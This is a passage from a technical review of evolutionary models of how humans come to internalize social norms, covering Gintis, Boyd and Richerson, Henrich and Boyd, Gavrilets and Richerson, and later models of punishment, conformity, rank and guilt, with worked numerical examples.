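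He also considers assortative mating, in which people marry partners like themselves. If a fraction z of people marry someone with the same alleles and norms, and the rest marry at random, a growing line of internalizers multiplies each generation by

½(1 + t)(1 − u)(1 + z).

With the same values of t and u, this is above 1 only if z is above 0.62. The online copy of the article has an extra factor of z in this expression. That must be an error, because it would make the expression zero under random mating, when it should be ½(1 + t)(1 − u). Following the marriages through one generation gives the expression without the extra z.

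Gintis thinks some combination of these conditions is plausible. But a z of 0.62 alone is a demanding condition, because it means most internalizers find one another even when they are rare. The model therefore explains the persistence of internalization much better than its origin.

### How a costly norm hitchhikes

Gintis then adds an altruistic norm A, which benefits the group but lowers the fitness of the people who follow it by a fraction s. Children acquire it in the same way as C, and only if they have allele *a*. With s = 0.05, the possible types are:

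| Allele *a*? | Norms held | Fitness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Beneficial and altruistic | (1 − u)(1 + t)(1 − s) | 1.173 |
| Yes | Beneficial only | (1 − u)(1 + t) | 1.235 |
| Yes | Altruistic only | (1 − u)(1 − s) | 0.903 |
| Yes | Neither | 1 − u | 0.950 |
| No | Neither | 1 | 1.000 |

The altruist in the first row has more offspring than a person who can't internalize norms, but fewer than a neighbour who holds only the beneficial norm. One might therefore expect people like that neighbour to take over the population.

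Suppose nearly everyone holds both norms, and one woman lacks the altruistic one. Because she avoids its cost, she has 1/(1 − s) times as many children as other people. Her husband is an altruist, so half of her children take after her, and elders then convert a fraction γ of those. She leaves (1 − γ)/(1 − s) non-altruistic successors, which is fewer than one if

s < γ.

With γ = 0.3 and s = 0.05, each non-altruist leaves 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74, non-altruists in the next generation. Their number therefore falls by about a quarter each generation, even though each has more children than an altruist. If s is greater than γ, non-altruists take over and the population keeps only the beneficial norm.

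Gintis describes altruistic norms as hitchhiking on beneficial ones. In the model, the beneficial norm makes the allele advantageous, while teaching by elders maintains the altruistic norm, which is why neither t nor u appears in the condition s < γ. But the allele and both norms together must presumably still increase fitness, as in Simon's condition d > c. With these values of t and u, an altruist has lower fitness than a person without the allele once s exceeds 0.19, even if γ is 0.3. The condition s < γ doesn't reflect this because rare *b* alleles almost always occur together with an *a*, so their carriers internalize norms like everyone else.

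People also drop norms that don't pay. Gintis therefore lets carriers of the allele copy people they meet who have higher fitness, at a rate α. This tempts altruists to give up norm A, so the condition for altruism to be stable becomes

α < (γ − s)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.3 and s = 0.05, the limit is 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36. But the state in which people hold only the beneficial norm is stable when α is above (γ − s)/(1 + γ − s), which is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. When α is between 0.2 and 0.36, either norm can last once it is common, so which one a society has depends on its history.

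Gintis expects copying to be weak in practice, because people don't learn useful norms and altruistic norms as separate categories. Many people believe, for instance, that immoral acts lead to disease, just as poor hygiene does. He also suggests that a norm of punishing shirkers can hitchhike more easily than a norm of always cooperating, because following it usually requires less sacrifice.

### Harmful norms and the 256 groups

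The condition s < γ doesn't depend on whether the norm helps anybody. Elders could keep a dangerous display of physical prowess going just as well as a habit of generosity. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, had made the same point with a purely cultural model, which has no internalization gene. The costly norm in that model could be a habit of helping strangers, a wasteful ritual, or an ineffective remedy for illness.

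A norm that lowers fitness always disappears if nobody outside the family promotes it. Suppose instead that elders convert 30 per cent of the children who would otherwise lack the norm in families where only one parent holds it, and that this teaching works at the same speed as payoff-based copying. A norm that lowers fitness by up to 13 per cent then spreads to everyone from any starting share. One that lowers it by up to about 16 per cent is stable once everyone has it. A norm that lowers fitness even more can survive only in part of the population, and only if elders also convert some children from families where neither parent holds it.

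Gintis uses multilevel selection to explain why most internalized norms are nevertheless helpful. His 2003 article simulates 256 groups, initially of 100 members each, on a 16 × 16 grid whose opposite edges join. Each group has its own version of norm A, with an effect between −1 and 1. If half the members follow a version with an effect of 0.8, everyone in the group gains 0.4 in fitness. The fitness loss s varies between groups from 0.01 to 0.10, γ from 0 to 0.60, α from 0 to 0.5, and z from 0 to 0.70. In each round, typically 5 per cent of each group move to a neighbouring one. Migrants keep their genes and the beneficial norm but lose the altruistic one, which makes altruism harder to sustain. When a group becomes too small, a copy of another group replaces it.

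The simulations always settled down within 100 rounds, with these results:

| | Average at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people following norm A | 10% | above 85% |
| Effect of norm A on the group | about 0 | above 0.9 |
| Teaching by elders, γ | 30% | at least 45% |
| Copying of fitter people, α | 25% | 9% |

No group with a harmful norm survived. Groups without internalization also disappeared quickly unless more than 20 per cent of people moved each round. Copying fell because it helps the individuals who do it but lowers the fitness of their group.

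Altruism spread and harmful norms disappeared because groups with helpful norms grew faster, which didn't require other groups to die out. A run of 100 rounds typically had more than 1,500 extinctions, but Gintis attributes only the changes in γ and α to them. He concludes that altruism in his model doesn't depend on multilevel selection, since neither the gene nor the norm declines within a group. That is true of altruism's persistence, but his explanation of why the surviving norms are helpful does depend on differences between groups.

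At the start of the simulation, 26 of the 100 members of each group already have the allele, and most of those also hold the beneficial norm. The simulation therefore shows internalization spreading when it is already fairly common, but doesn't explain how it could spread from a few internalizers. Altruism also spread only when the average z at the start was at least 0.125. The helpful norms also bring large benefits for a small sacrifice, since the best of them can add up to 1 to everyone's fitness while reducing each follower's fitness by at most 10 per cent. A norm that reduced followers' fitness by 10 per cent and gave the group only a little more than that would be a much harder test.

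### Could people follow the useful norm without internalizing it?

The model's central assumption is that people without the allele can't acquire the beneficial norm. But if handwashing prevents disease, a person without the allele who cares only about her own health can also wash her hands. She gets the benefit t without losing u, and she never has to learn the altruistic norm.

Suppose that people without the allele follow the beneficial norm with probability m, for purely selfish reasons. Their average fitness is 1 + 0.3m. An internalizer who holds only the beneficial norm has a fitness of 1.235, so she does better if m is below 0.78. If she also holds an altruistic norm with s = 0.05, her fitness is 1.173 and m must be below 0.58. With s = 0.10, it must be below 0.37. Selfish people can therefore outdo internalizers who hold an altruistic norm, even if they often fail to recognize a beneficial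 one.

Gintis replies that non-internalizers could copy the norm but don't want to. Natural selection gave people desires for things like food, rest and sex, which promoted fitness in the past, rather than a desire for fitness itself. In a constant environment, acting on these desires serves fitness well. But he argues that culture changed human environments much faster than genes could adapt, so people's unsocialized desires came to differ from what would raise their fitness.

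Suppose people have recently begun to store grain for the winter. A man with strong inherited appetites sees his neighbour eat sparingly in autumn. He doesn't envy her, because by his standards she is doing worse, even though more of her children than his will survive until spring. Imitation won't change his behaviour, because he copies people who have what he wants, but a norm of thrift that changes what he wants could lead him to eat less.

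This answer works well for norms whose benefits people don't desire or don't notice, but less well when people already want the benefit, such as avoiding a painful illness. It also fits awkwardly with how Gintis models copying. In his model, carriers of the allele switch to norms that bring higher fitness, so they can somehow tell which norms those are, yet people without the allele gain nothing from the same information.

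Gintis (2011), in *Gene–culture coevolution and the nature of human sociality*, gives a more specific account of how internalization first became advantageous. In a complex culture, children need many years to learn skills such as hunting or preparing nutritious food, and practising them brings no immediate reward. Children who respond to their teachers' rewards and sanctions learn more and later have more offspring. This makes it plausible that a child couldn't simply work out which lessons to follow. But a child who practises to please her teacher is complying instrumentally, and would learn the skill just as well without valuing it for its own sake. The account still needs to explain why selection favoured children who came to value the skill itself.

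The value of internalizing norms also depends on how fast conditions change. Gintis notes that genes can encode whatever stays constant over many generations, and that individuals have to learn for themselves about conditions that change within a lifetime. Learning from elders is most useful in between, when conditions are similar but not identical to those of the previous generation. A disposition to internalize what elders teach should therefore help only in that middle range. If conditions change faster, the norms are out of date by the time a child has absorbed them.

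### Telling useful norms from costly ones

Biologists have also asked why people didn't evolve to internalize useful norms and reject altruistic ones. Gintis replies that norms have no clear inherent marks by which a gene could sort them. An altruistic norm with such a mark would die out, and an unmarked one would replace it. He adds that a complex ability to discriminate would need a series of mutations, each beneficial, which he considers implausible. Simon relies more on the limits of human reasoning, arguing that people distinguish very imperfectly between lessons for their own good and lessons for the good of others.

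His model gives a rough idea of how imperfect they would have to be. Suppose a sceptical learner rejects a fraction r of the costly lessons and, by mistake, a fraction e of the useful ones. She saves rc and loses ed, so scepticism benefits her if r/e is greater than d/c. With d = 0.5 and c = 0.25, she only has to be more than twice as likely to reject a costly lesson as a useful one. That doesn't seem very difficult, since a lesson that tells her to give food to strangers is at least a little suspicious. But if c were 0.025, she would have to be more than 20 times as likely to reject a costly lesson, and any effort she spent on checking would raise the requirement further.

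Docility is therefore much safer from this objection when the tax is small. The same reasoning suggests that surviving altruistic norms should either reduce their followers' fitness only slightly or be hard to tell apart from useful norms. Gintis similarly suggests that because telling the truth usually benefits the speaker, people easily come to treat it as a moral duty and tell the truth even when it doesn't benefit them.

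### Later criticism

Morin's *Is cooperation a maladaptive by-product of social learning?* (2014) discusses Simon's argument as the docility hypothesis. The hypothesis treats altruism as a side effect of a generally useful ability, one that harms the altruist. It therefore requires people to absorb harmful lessons nearly as faithfully as useful ones. If children readily forget, reinterpret or ignore what they are taught, the harmful lessons may not last long enough to produce much altruism.

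Other critics doubted that cultural learning favours altruism as reliably as many researchers supposed. Lehmann and Feldman (2008), in *The co-evolution of culturally inherited altruistic helping and cultural transmission*, modelled people who learn whether to help others in their group, while a separate gene determines how they learn. Groups form at random each generation. Contrary to a widely held view, helping was much harder to evolve with conformist learning, in which people tend to adopt whatever is common in their group. Simon had already raised a different objection, that if conformist learning made people adopt costly traits, selection would favour individuals who conformed less.

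Helping did evolve, in groups of any size, when everyone with the learning gene copied a single leader, because this made group members alike. Lehmann and Feldman note that if each person copies the leader with probability τ and otherwise copies someone at random, the chance that two members of a large group both got their trait from the leader is about τ². With τ = 0.8 this is 0.64, so help that takes 1 unit from the helper can spread if it gives the others more than about 1.6 units in total. But the helping did little to spread the gene for copying a leader. They conclude that some outside factor must explain why such ways of learning arise and persist.

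Simon's and Gintis's models both include such a factor (d in Simon's, the benefit t of norm C in Gintis's), so this result doesn't refute them. But it means that altruism can do little to help the capacity to learn it evolve, so the evolution of that capacity depends almost entirely on d and t being large enough.

Lehmann, Feldman and Foster, in *Cultural transmission can inhibit the evolution of altruistic helping*, compared genetic inheritance with two forms of cultural inheritance, including one in which people imitate strategies that bring higher payoffs, and concluded that culture can hold altruism back. Cognition and Culture's *Is culture what makes us cooperate?*, a comment on this research, highlights the suggestion that individual learning may play a larger part in social behaviour than most evolutionists believe. That would weaken the docility argument, since people who learn from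 their own experience can find out which norms lower their payoffs.

Charles Efferson was more favourable in *Two Book Reviews of A Cooperative Species* (2012), where he reviewed a 2011 book by Samuel Bowles and Gintis that develops the argument further. He accepted that the capacity to internalize norms can evolve in theory and can then sustain altruism. He thought there was most room for disagreement about conditions in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages in which much of human social psychology probably evolved. The evidence clearly shows that the climate was unstable, which suits an argument based on rapid change. But there is far less evidence about how people lived together, and Efferson points out that every candidate theory of altruism works under the right conditions.

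He also thought Bowles and Gintis paid too little attention to why other species haven't taken the same path, since many animals learn socially and are hostile to outsiders. In 2003, Gintis had answered that culture is rudimentary in other animals and that he knew of no confirmed case of internalization among them, though he thought dogs might be an exception because of their long domestication. Efferson cites experiments in which common marmosets gave food to others without gaining anything themselves, while chimpanzees were indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members. If Gintis is right about animal culture, the marmosets' generosity must have some other source, which might also explain part of human generosity.

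## Punished norms and the Gavrilets–Richerson model, 1992 to 2017

In Gintis's model, elders keep a burdensome norm going by teaching it to children. Adults can also keep it going by punishing people who break it, but then modelers have to explain who bears the burden of punishing and why people who comply out of fear would also come to value the norm.

### Punishment can stabilize almost anything

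The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson published the basic result in 1992, in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. To see why the title includes "anything else", suppose a village of 20 people requires everyone to fast on certain days. Fasting lowers a person's payoff by 1 unit. Each villager who catches someone eating lowers that person's payoff by 0.4 and their own by 0.2.

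If the other 19 all punish him, he loses 7.6 by breaking the rule and only 1 by keeping it, so he fasts. He would do so whether fasting saved food for the winter or achieved nothing, because its effect on the village isn't part of the comparison. If nobody punished, he would eat, so the same village could equally well settle on having no rule.

In *Culture-Gene Coevolution, Large-Scale Cooperation and the Shaping of Human Social Psychology*, Chudek, Zhao and Henrich treat useless and harmful customs as something a theory of cooperation has to explain. Their examples include food taboos and eating the brains of dead relatives. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* adds norms of sexual purity, which people in some cultures enforce by punishing those who break them.

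It is harder to explain why anyone punishes. A villager who fasts but never punishes anyone saves the 0.2 and lives in the same orderly village. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, call such people second-order free riders. Boyd and Richerson's solution was for villagers to punish those who fail to punish, then those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd accept the logic but doubt that people behave like this.

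### A little conformity goes a long way

Henrich and Boyd cut the series short after a finite number of stages and added conformist learning. People in their model also copy those who do well. If a share p of people follow some practice, that share changes by

p(1 − p)[(1 − k)D + k(2p − 1)],

where k is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1, and D is the payoff advantage of following the practice, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The conformity term is positive when more than half of people follow the practice.

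When nearly everyone cooperates and nobody punishes, free riders do better, so D is −1, and conformity can maintain cooperation only if k is above 1/2. Henrich and Boyd think such a high k is very unlikely, because a new practice could then never spread, however useful it was.

Conformity can sustain punishment much more easily than it can sustain fasting. Suppose the villagers forget to fast, or to punish, 1 per cent of the time. Someone who never fasts saves 1 on every fast day, while someone who fasts but never punishes saves only about 20 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.04, because few neighbours forget and need punishing. If e is the rate of mistakes, f the punisher's loss and h the loss to the person punished, the conformity needed to keep punishment going is roughly ef/h. Each further stage of punishment multiplies this by the expected number of mistakes in the group, which is 0.2 here.

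| What conformity has to sustain | Minimum strength k |
|---|---|
| Fasting, if nobody punishes | 0.5 |
| Punishing people who eat | 0.005 |
| Punishing people who fail to punish eaters | 0.001 |
| Punishing people who fail to do that | 0.0002 |

Conformity will therefore be strong enough to sustain punishment at some stage, however weak it is, provided the group averages less than one mistake. People at that stage then punish those who fail to punish at the stage before, which makes punishing at that earlier stage advantageous. The same process repeats at each earlier stage, back to the original rule.

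Penalties can sometimes sustain a norm even when they are smaller than the loss from complying. If they equal 80 per cent of that loss, conformity with a strength of about 0.17 can make up the rest. Henrich and Boyd suggest this may be why Americans wait in line, and why they pay more tax than the penalties for evasion seem to warrant.

Competition between groups can also sustain punishment. In the model from *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003), a cooperator does worse than a free rider by the same amount however many free riders there are, but a punisher loses less when she has fewer people to punish. In the village, she loses 2 if ten people eat on a fast day, 0.2 if one does, and nothing if they all fast. Once offences are rare, competition between groups only has to outweigh a small disadvantage to each punisher. Boyd and colleagues conclude that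 altruistic punishment can evolve even among people who meet once and anonymously.

### Genes for following local rules

So far, nobody in the village needs an inherited disposition to follow norms. Henrich and Boyd next asked which genes would spread once a community had settled on cooperation enforced by punishment. They considered a rare gene that makes its carriers slightly less likely to break the norm by mistake. In the fasting village, a woman who forgets 9 times in 1,000 instead of 10 loses 0.001 × 7.6 less to punishment and 0.001 × 1 more to fasting. She gains about 0.007 per fast day, so her gene spreads. The gene might make her prefer the prescribed behavior or conform more.

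Sanctions are essential to this result. If penalties fall far short of the cost of complying and strong conformity alone sustains the norm, selection can instead favour genes for *more* mistakes. Henrich and Boyd calculate that this requires k to be at least a third, which they consider much too high to be realistic.

A gene for a particular kind of cooperation has another drawback, because communities cooperate in different activities. Some do so in fishing but not in war, and others do the reverse. Henrich and Boyd point out that people with a general inclination to cooperate would sometimes do so where their neighbours don't, and end up worse off. A disposition to adopt whatever rule local people enforce would avoid this.

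In 2011, Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich built a hypothesis around this disposition, which they called norm psychology. They argued that early humans lived in communities that had different rules and punished people who broke them. People who learned the local rules quickly and were motivated to follow them were punished less, so selection favoured these traits. As Chudek and colleagues describe it, norm psychology includes default expectations, biases in memory and ways of inferring rules from what people do.

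The hypothesis holds only if norms last long enough to affect selection on genes but vary too much for genes to encode them directly. Chudek and colleagues describe neighbouring communities in the same environment where one cooperates only in warfare and fishing, and another, just downstream, only in house-building and communal rituals. Chance may push a community from one stable rule to another, and successful communities may then spread their rules through conquest, faster growth or imitation by others. Evidence from New Guinea suggests that even conquest, the slowest of these, can take effect within 500 to 1,000 years.

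Lehmann and Feldman found that conformist learning makes helping harder to evolve, which seems to count against this account. Chudek and colleagues reply that such models make different assumptions about the strength of cultural learning relative to mixing between groups, and about whether several stable outcomes exist. They consider those assumptions hard to support with evidence from human societies.

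A person could meet all these demands without internalizing anything, by learning the rules well and obeying them when sanctions make it worthwhile. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of this literature, notes that following punished norms is generally in an individual's own interest. Internalization might still help people who misjudge the risk of punishment. If the earlier compliance condition has a cost of 1, a sanction of 1.5 and a norm value of 1, and others detect 80 per cent of violations, breaking the norm loses 0.2 on average. A selfish woman who estimates the detection rate at 60 per cent expects to gain 0.1 by breaking the norm, so she breaks it and does worse on average. With an internalization weight of 0.1 she would comply, because complying would be worth an extra 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, to her in units of payoff, which is more than the 0.1 she expects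 to gain.

On a street she knows is empty, she would litter, because she would gain 1 and a weight of 0.1 is too small to stop her. Sanctions and misjudgement could therefore favour weak internalization, but they don't explain why some people give up a lot to comply when nobody is watching.

### The 2017 model

In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson let the internalization weight η evolve under peer punishment. Two later papers help show how the model works. Lozano and colleagues reused its utility function and reproduction rules, and Kido and Takezawa replicated it before adding conformity.

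Agents live in groups. In each round, an agent chooses whether to contribute to a collective action (x = 1 or 0) and whether to punish members who don't (y = 1 or 0). Leaving punishment aside, its payoff is

π = bP − cx,

where c is the cost of contributing, P measures the group's success, and b converts success into a benefit for each member.

The collective action takes one of two forms, both of which Gavrilets had reviewed in *Collective action problem in heterogeneous groups* (2015). In a struggle against nature, such as defence against predators, a group's success P depends on its own total effort X. A simple example is P = X/(X + X₀), where X₀ is the effort that gives half the maximum success. In a struggle against other groups, success depends on effort relative to theirs, so P = X/X̄, where X̄ is the average effort of all groups.

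Suppose b and c are both 1 and groups average four contributors. If one more member of a group contributes, everyone in the group gains 1/4, including her, but contributing reduces her own payoff by 1. She ends up 0.75 worse off, so a selfish agent free rides.

In the struggle between groups, the average of X/X̄ over all groups is always 1, so if every group doubles its effort, no group becomes more successful and everyone's payoff falls. Contributing helps a group only by making other groups less successful. Internalized cooperation in this game therefore leaves the population as a whole worse off, even when selection favours it.

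Punishers pay to reduce the payoffs of the free riders in their group. With π now including these costs and penalties, the norm-utility function has separate norm values for contributing (v) and punishing (w):

U = (1 − η)π + η(vx + wy).

From time to time, an agent reconsiders its behaviour. It assumes the others will repeat what they did in the last round and chooses the x and y that give it the highest utility. Game theorists call this myopic best response. Because the agent doesn't look ahead, it punishes only if the norm makes punishing increase its own utility, never to reform anyone.

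An agent inherits η from its parent, with occasional random mutations, and keeps it for life, but it doesn't inherit its behaviour. At the end of each generation, selection acts first on groups and then on individuals. Each new group descends from an old one, and groups that put more effort into the collective action are more likely to leave descendants. Within the groups that do, agents with higher payoffs are more likely to become parents. Half of the young then move to other groups.

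In Kido and Takezawa's replication, groups of 16 play 40 rounds per generation, and an agent reconsiders its behaviour in a quarter of rounds on average. Weights again start near zero. The researchers ran each setting 25 times for 30,000 generations.

In their version, Lozano and colleagues also subtract two terms from fitness. One is for the effort of working out the most profitable action and falls as η rises. The other is for internalizing the norm and rises with η. If the coefficient on calculation were larger, internalization would have a private advantage, much like docility in Simon's model. They set both coefficients to 0.1, so the two terms always total 0.1 and together neither favour nor oppose internalization.

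### What evolved

Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions. Intermediate levels of η were usually the most common, though some populations also contained a few oversocialized and undersocialized individuals at the extremes. Internalization evolved much more easily, and changed behaviour much more, when groups promoted the punishment of free riders, while promoting only participation was ineffective. Lozano and colleagues add that the 2017 model produced less internalization in larger groups when the groups struggled against each other.

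Gavrilets and Richerson tried nine combinations of the two norm values. Kido and Takezawa tried 121, varying each value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Cooperation evolved when the norm's value for punishing was high enough relative to its value for contributing. For those combinations, more than 80 per cent of agents contributed, 30 to 50 per cent punished, and the average η was between 0.2 and 0.4.

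Kido and Takezawa found that cooperative populations divided into vigilantes, who had strongly internalized the norm of punishing, and selfish agents, who contributed to avoid punishment, so an average weight of 0.3 doesn't mean that a typical agent has that weight.

They also found that placing too much value on contributing can reduce cooperation. When the values of contributing and punishing were both 0.5, cooperation evolved reliably. When they raised the value of contributing to 1 and left punishing at 0.5, only about 3 per cent of agents contributed.

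### Why a norm of punishing works better

An illustration, with numbers chosen for simplicity rather than taken from the model, shows why the two norms have such different effects. Suppose that contributing costs an agent 0.8 after allowing for her share of the benefit. Punishing costs 0.2 in any round when somebody free rides, and the norm gives each act a value of 0.5. By the earlier compliance condition, an agent punishes if η is above

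0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286,

but contributes without any threat of punishment only if η is above

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615.

As weights increase from zero, agents therefore begin to punish long before any of them would contribute unprompted. Suppose also that each punisher takes 0.3 from every free rider. Three punishers together take 0.9 from each free rider, which is more than the 0.8 an agent saves by free riding, so even an agent with η = 0 contributes.

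| Weight η | What the agent does if nobody else punishes | What she does if three others punish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | free rides | contributes |
| 0.3 | free rides, but punishes other free riders | contributes and punishes |
| 0.7 | contributes and punishes | contributes and punishes |

The agent with a weight of 0.3 begins as a hypocrite, punishing free riders while free riding herself, because the norm's value outweighs the cost of punishing but not the cost of contributing. She contributes once two others like her punish free riders. Their penalties reduce her gain from free riding to 0.2, which is less than the value she places on contributing, 0.3 × 0.5/0.7, or about 0.21. Three agents with weights of 0.3 can therefore make a whole group contribute.

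If the norm valued only contributing, changes in η below 0.615 would not affect behaviour. An agent whose η rose above 0.615 would lose 0.8 a round without changing her neighbours' choices.

The same numbers suggest why a high value on contributing can backfire. Suppose an agent with η = 0.5 is the first internalizer in a group of free riders. If both norm values are 0.5, she punishes but doesn't contribute, and loses 0.2 a round. If the value of contributing is 1 instead, she also contributes and loses 1.0, five times as much. Kido and Takezawa similarly suggest that free riders exploit agents who internalize a norm of contributing.

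All this depends on the assumption that punishing reduces an individual's payoff less than contributing does. If it reduced the payoff more, weights would pass the threshold for contributing before the one for punishing. Henrich and Boyd make the same assumption, which seems reasonable when a punisher can rely on gossip or ridicule, but less so when offenders are likely to hit back.

In the case of the woman with the empty bottle, an agent with a weight of 0.3 would scold other people for littering but drop her own bottle on an empty street. In the illustration, though, once punishers have made everyone in a group contribute, agents with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 behave alike and receive the same payoffs. Selection within the group then favors neither, so weights high enough to produce unobserved compliance can become common by chance. These weights lower payoffs again only when their carriers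 move to a group of free riders, or when agents can break the norm unseen, a possibility the illustration leaves out.

### How much depends on competition between groups

Punishers still do slightly worse than the selfish members of their own group. Agents begin each generation with randomly chosen actions, so there are always some early free riders to punish. If punishing them takes five of the 40 rounds, punishers lose an average of 0.025 a round. This is much less than the 0.8 a round that a lone contributor loses, but it is enough for selection within groups to reduce the number of punishers.

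Cooperative groups must therefore leave more descendants than others, and the reproduction rule gives them a large advantage. In both later versions, a group's chance of being copied is proportional to its members' total effort, so a group with 12 contributors leaves four times as many daughter groups as a group with 3. The rule doesn't subtract the fitness that members lose by contributing and punishing. Suppose instead that groups of 16 reproduced in proportion to their members' average fitness, with a baseline of 1, b = c = 1 and six contributors in the average group. The group with 12 contributors would then leave only about 1.7 times as many daughter groups as the group with 3, even before subtracting the fitness lost to punishment. How widely internalization evolves probably depends heavily on which reproduction rule is used.

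Migration works in the opposite direction. Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, shows that an altruistic gene spreads only if

β × benefit > cost,

where the benefit is what a person gains from having altruists in her group, and β measures assortment, as σ does in Alger and Weibull's model. In the 2017 model half of the young leave, which keeps β low by keeping groups genetically similar. Kido and Takezawa say this is more migration than researchers have observed among hunter-gatherers.

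Gavrilets and Richerson measured how much groups differed with an index called F<sub>ST</sub>, which is 0 if all groups have the same mix and 1 if they are completely different. In a typical run, the index for η stayed small throughout, but the index for cooperation rose sharply between about the 1,150th and 1,250th generations. This means that groups with similar genes were behaving very differently. Cooperation then became common across the population.

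Punishment can produce this effect because a group's behaviour may depend on a few individuals. In the illustration, a group with two punishers free rides and a group with three cooperates. Suppose 10 per cent of all agents are punishers and groups of 16 form at random. To be in a cooperative group, a punisher needs at least two other punishers among her 15 groupmates, which happens 45 per cent of the time, while a selfish agent needs at least three, which happens 18 per cent of the time. Punishers therefore live in cooperative groups more than twice as often as selfish agents, only because each punisher counts towards the three. Henrich's condition for altruism still holds, because a punisher whose presence makes her group cooperate receives part of the benefit herself.

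This works much less well when punishers are rare. Let B be the fitness an agent gains from living in a cooperative group rather than a group of free riders. If punishers already make up 10 per cent of the population, they spread when B is above about 0.4, counting only the fitness they lose by punishing in groups where it fails. At 2 per cent, they are rarely in a group with two others, and B must be about 6. In Kido and Takezawa's typical run, η rose for more than a thousand generations before cooperation took off. So the model needs mutation and chance to produce enough punishers before group competition can have much effect, although it starts with far less internalization than Gintis's simulation did.

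### Norms fixed from outside

The norm values v and w are fixed in the model, so every group has the same norm in every generation, and it always favours contributing and punishing. In a press release from NIMBioS, a mathematical biology institute in Tennessee, Gavrilets suggested that such models could help policymakers. He said that governments sometimes borrow institutions from other countries and that these attempts often fail miserably. Fixed norm values suit this problem because the government decides what to promote and wants to know whether people will adopt it.

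They suit the evolutionary question less well. Kido and Takezawa list the fixed norm as a limitation of their own version. They mention the view that norms in pre-modern societies were rules people didn't create for themselves, but they cite the Reformation, when conflicts between societies with different norms greatly changed people's behaviour and beliefs.

According to the norm-psychology hypothesis, people adopt whatever norms their community enforces, including useless ones, but the 2017 model includes no useless norms. Suppose that in half the groups the norm demands a useless ritual instead of a contribution, with the same costs and penalties. In those groups, three punishers then make everyone waste 0.8 a round. If 10 per cent of agents are punishers, they now spread only if the benefit of a cooperative group is above about 1.6, rather than 0.4. Competition between groups might remove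 the useless norms, as it removed harmful ones in Gintis's simulation, but Gavrilets and Richerson did not test this because their model has only one norm.

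## Models with guilt, conformity, rank and changing beliefs, 2020 to 2025

In the 2017 model, everyone has equal rank, punishers see every free rider, and the norm never changes. Later models are closer to real groups because they add bullies, unseen behavior, or changing ideas of right and wrong, mostly one at a time. In some of them, internalization barely evolves.

### Fights over the harvest

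Lozano and colleagues model agents who rob each other. Members of a group first contribute or free ride, everyone gets an equal benefit, and nobody punishes free riders. Each agent then starts a fight with a randomly chosen member of the group, so an agent has two fights a round on average, counting those that others start. The winner takes whatever the loser earned that round and gains a point of rank, while the loser drops a point. The higher-ranked fighter wins 90 per cent of the time, so agents who win early by luck tend to keep winning.

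Agents anticipate the robbery. The utility function multiplies their material payoff by a factor F that depends on their rank r:

U = (1 − η) × F(r) × material payoff + η × v × x, where F(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r/2)).

A high-ranked agent counts nearly all of her payoff, while a low-ranked agent expects to lose most of hers and counts very little of it. Rank therefore changes how strongly an agent must internalize the norm before she contributes. Suppose v is 1 and contributing lowers her payoff by 0.75, as in the earlier example of groups that average four contributors. She then contributes if η is above 0.75F/(0.75F + 1):

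| Rank | Factor F | Weight η needed to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| −4 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.42 |

In groups of eight with no limit on rank, the hierarchy stopped changing. The lower half contributed, while the upper half free rode and robbed them. Average η stayed very low. A few low-ranked agents had an η of around 0.3, but they were too poor to leave many offspring.

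Lozano and colleagues think the lower half contributed out of material interest, since they had to produce something to keep anything. Their utility function suggests they contributed because they had internalized the norm slightly. F shrinks the loss from contributing but can't turn it into a gain, so in this example an agent with η = 0 would free ride at any rank. At a rank of −10, however, a weight of 0.005 is enough to make an agent contribute, and about nine in ten agents exceed that even at the start of the simulation. Very weak internalization can apparently account for half of a population's contributions.

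The result changed when Lozano and colleagues limited rank to between 0 and the group size. Most agents ended up at the very top or bottom, where they often fought equals and won about half the time. They moved up and down, and payoffs hardly depended on rank. Average η rose to about 0.4, and between 70 and 90 per cent of agents contributed. With this limit, F never falls below a half, so by the calculation above no agent with a weight below 0.27 contributes.

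Robbery also reduces the advantage of free riding. In an average group with b = c = 1, a free rider earns 1 in a round and a contributor earns 0. An agent who then loses a fight and wins none ends the round with 0, whether or not she contributed. An agent who usually loses therefore gives up almost nothing by contributing, while one who usually wins keeps what she saves by free riding. If ranks change often, everyone spends some time among the losers, which weakens selection against contributors. Lozano and colleagues similarly suggest that a changing hierarchy can replace the punishment in the 2017 model.

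This worked less well in groups of 24, where ranks had a wider range and agents changed rank less. Payoffs again depended on rank, and η evolved to a lower level, though still higher than with unlimited rank.

In another version, rank fades by a fixed fraction each round, which keeps agents more equal. Faster fading raised η in groups of eight but lowered it in groups of 24. Lozano and colleagues explain that agents in the larger groups were nearly equal, so fights no longer mattered and the model resembled the 2017 one without punishment. The results held when they varied the benefit of the collective action, the norm value, the odds of winning a fight and several other settings.

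### Guilt and the norm it serves

Agents in these simulations inherit a weight for a norm, and the norm never changes. In *Internalizing Cooperative Norms in Group-Structured Populations* (2021), Erol Akçay and Jeremy Van Cleve instead let a cooperative norm evolve together with the motive to follow it. They use the indirect evolutionary approach, with guilt as the motive, and model populations with and without outside enforcement.

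A simple example, separate from their model, shows why it matters that both the norm and the strength of guilt can change. Suppose that contributing an amount x lowers an agent's payoff by x²/2 and gives her partner 2x. The norm is to contribute a, and guilt lowers her utility by g for each unit she falls short. Her best choice is then to contribute g or a, whichever is smaller. A demanding norm has no effect on people who feel no guilt, and strong guilt has little effect if the norm is to contribute little. A mutation that raises only one of the two may therefore leave behavior unchanged, in which case selection can't act on it.

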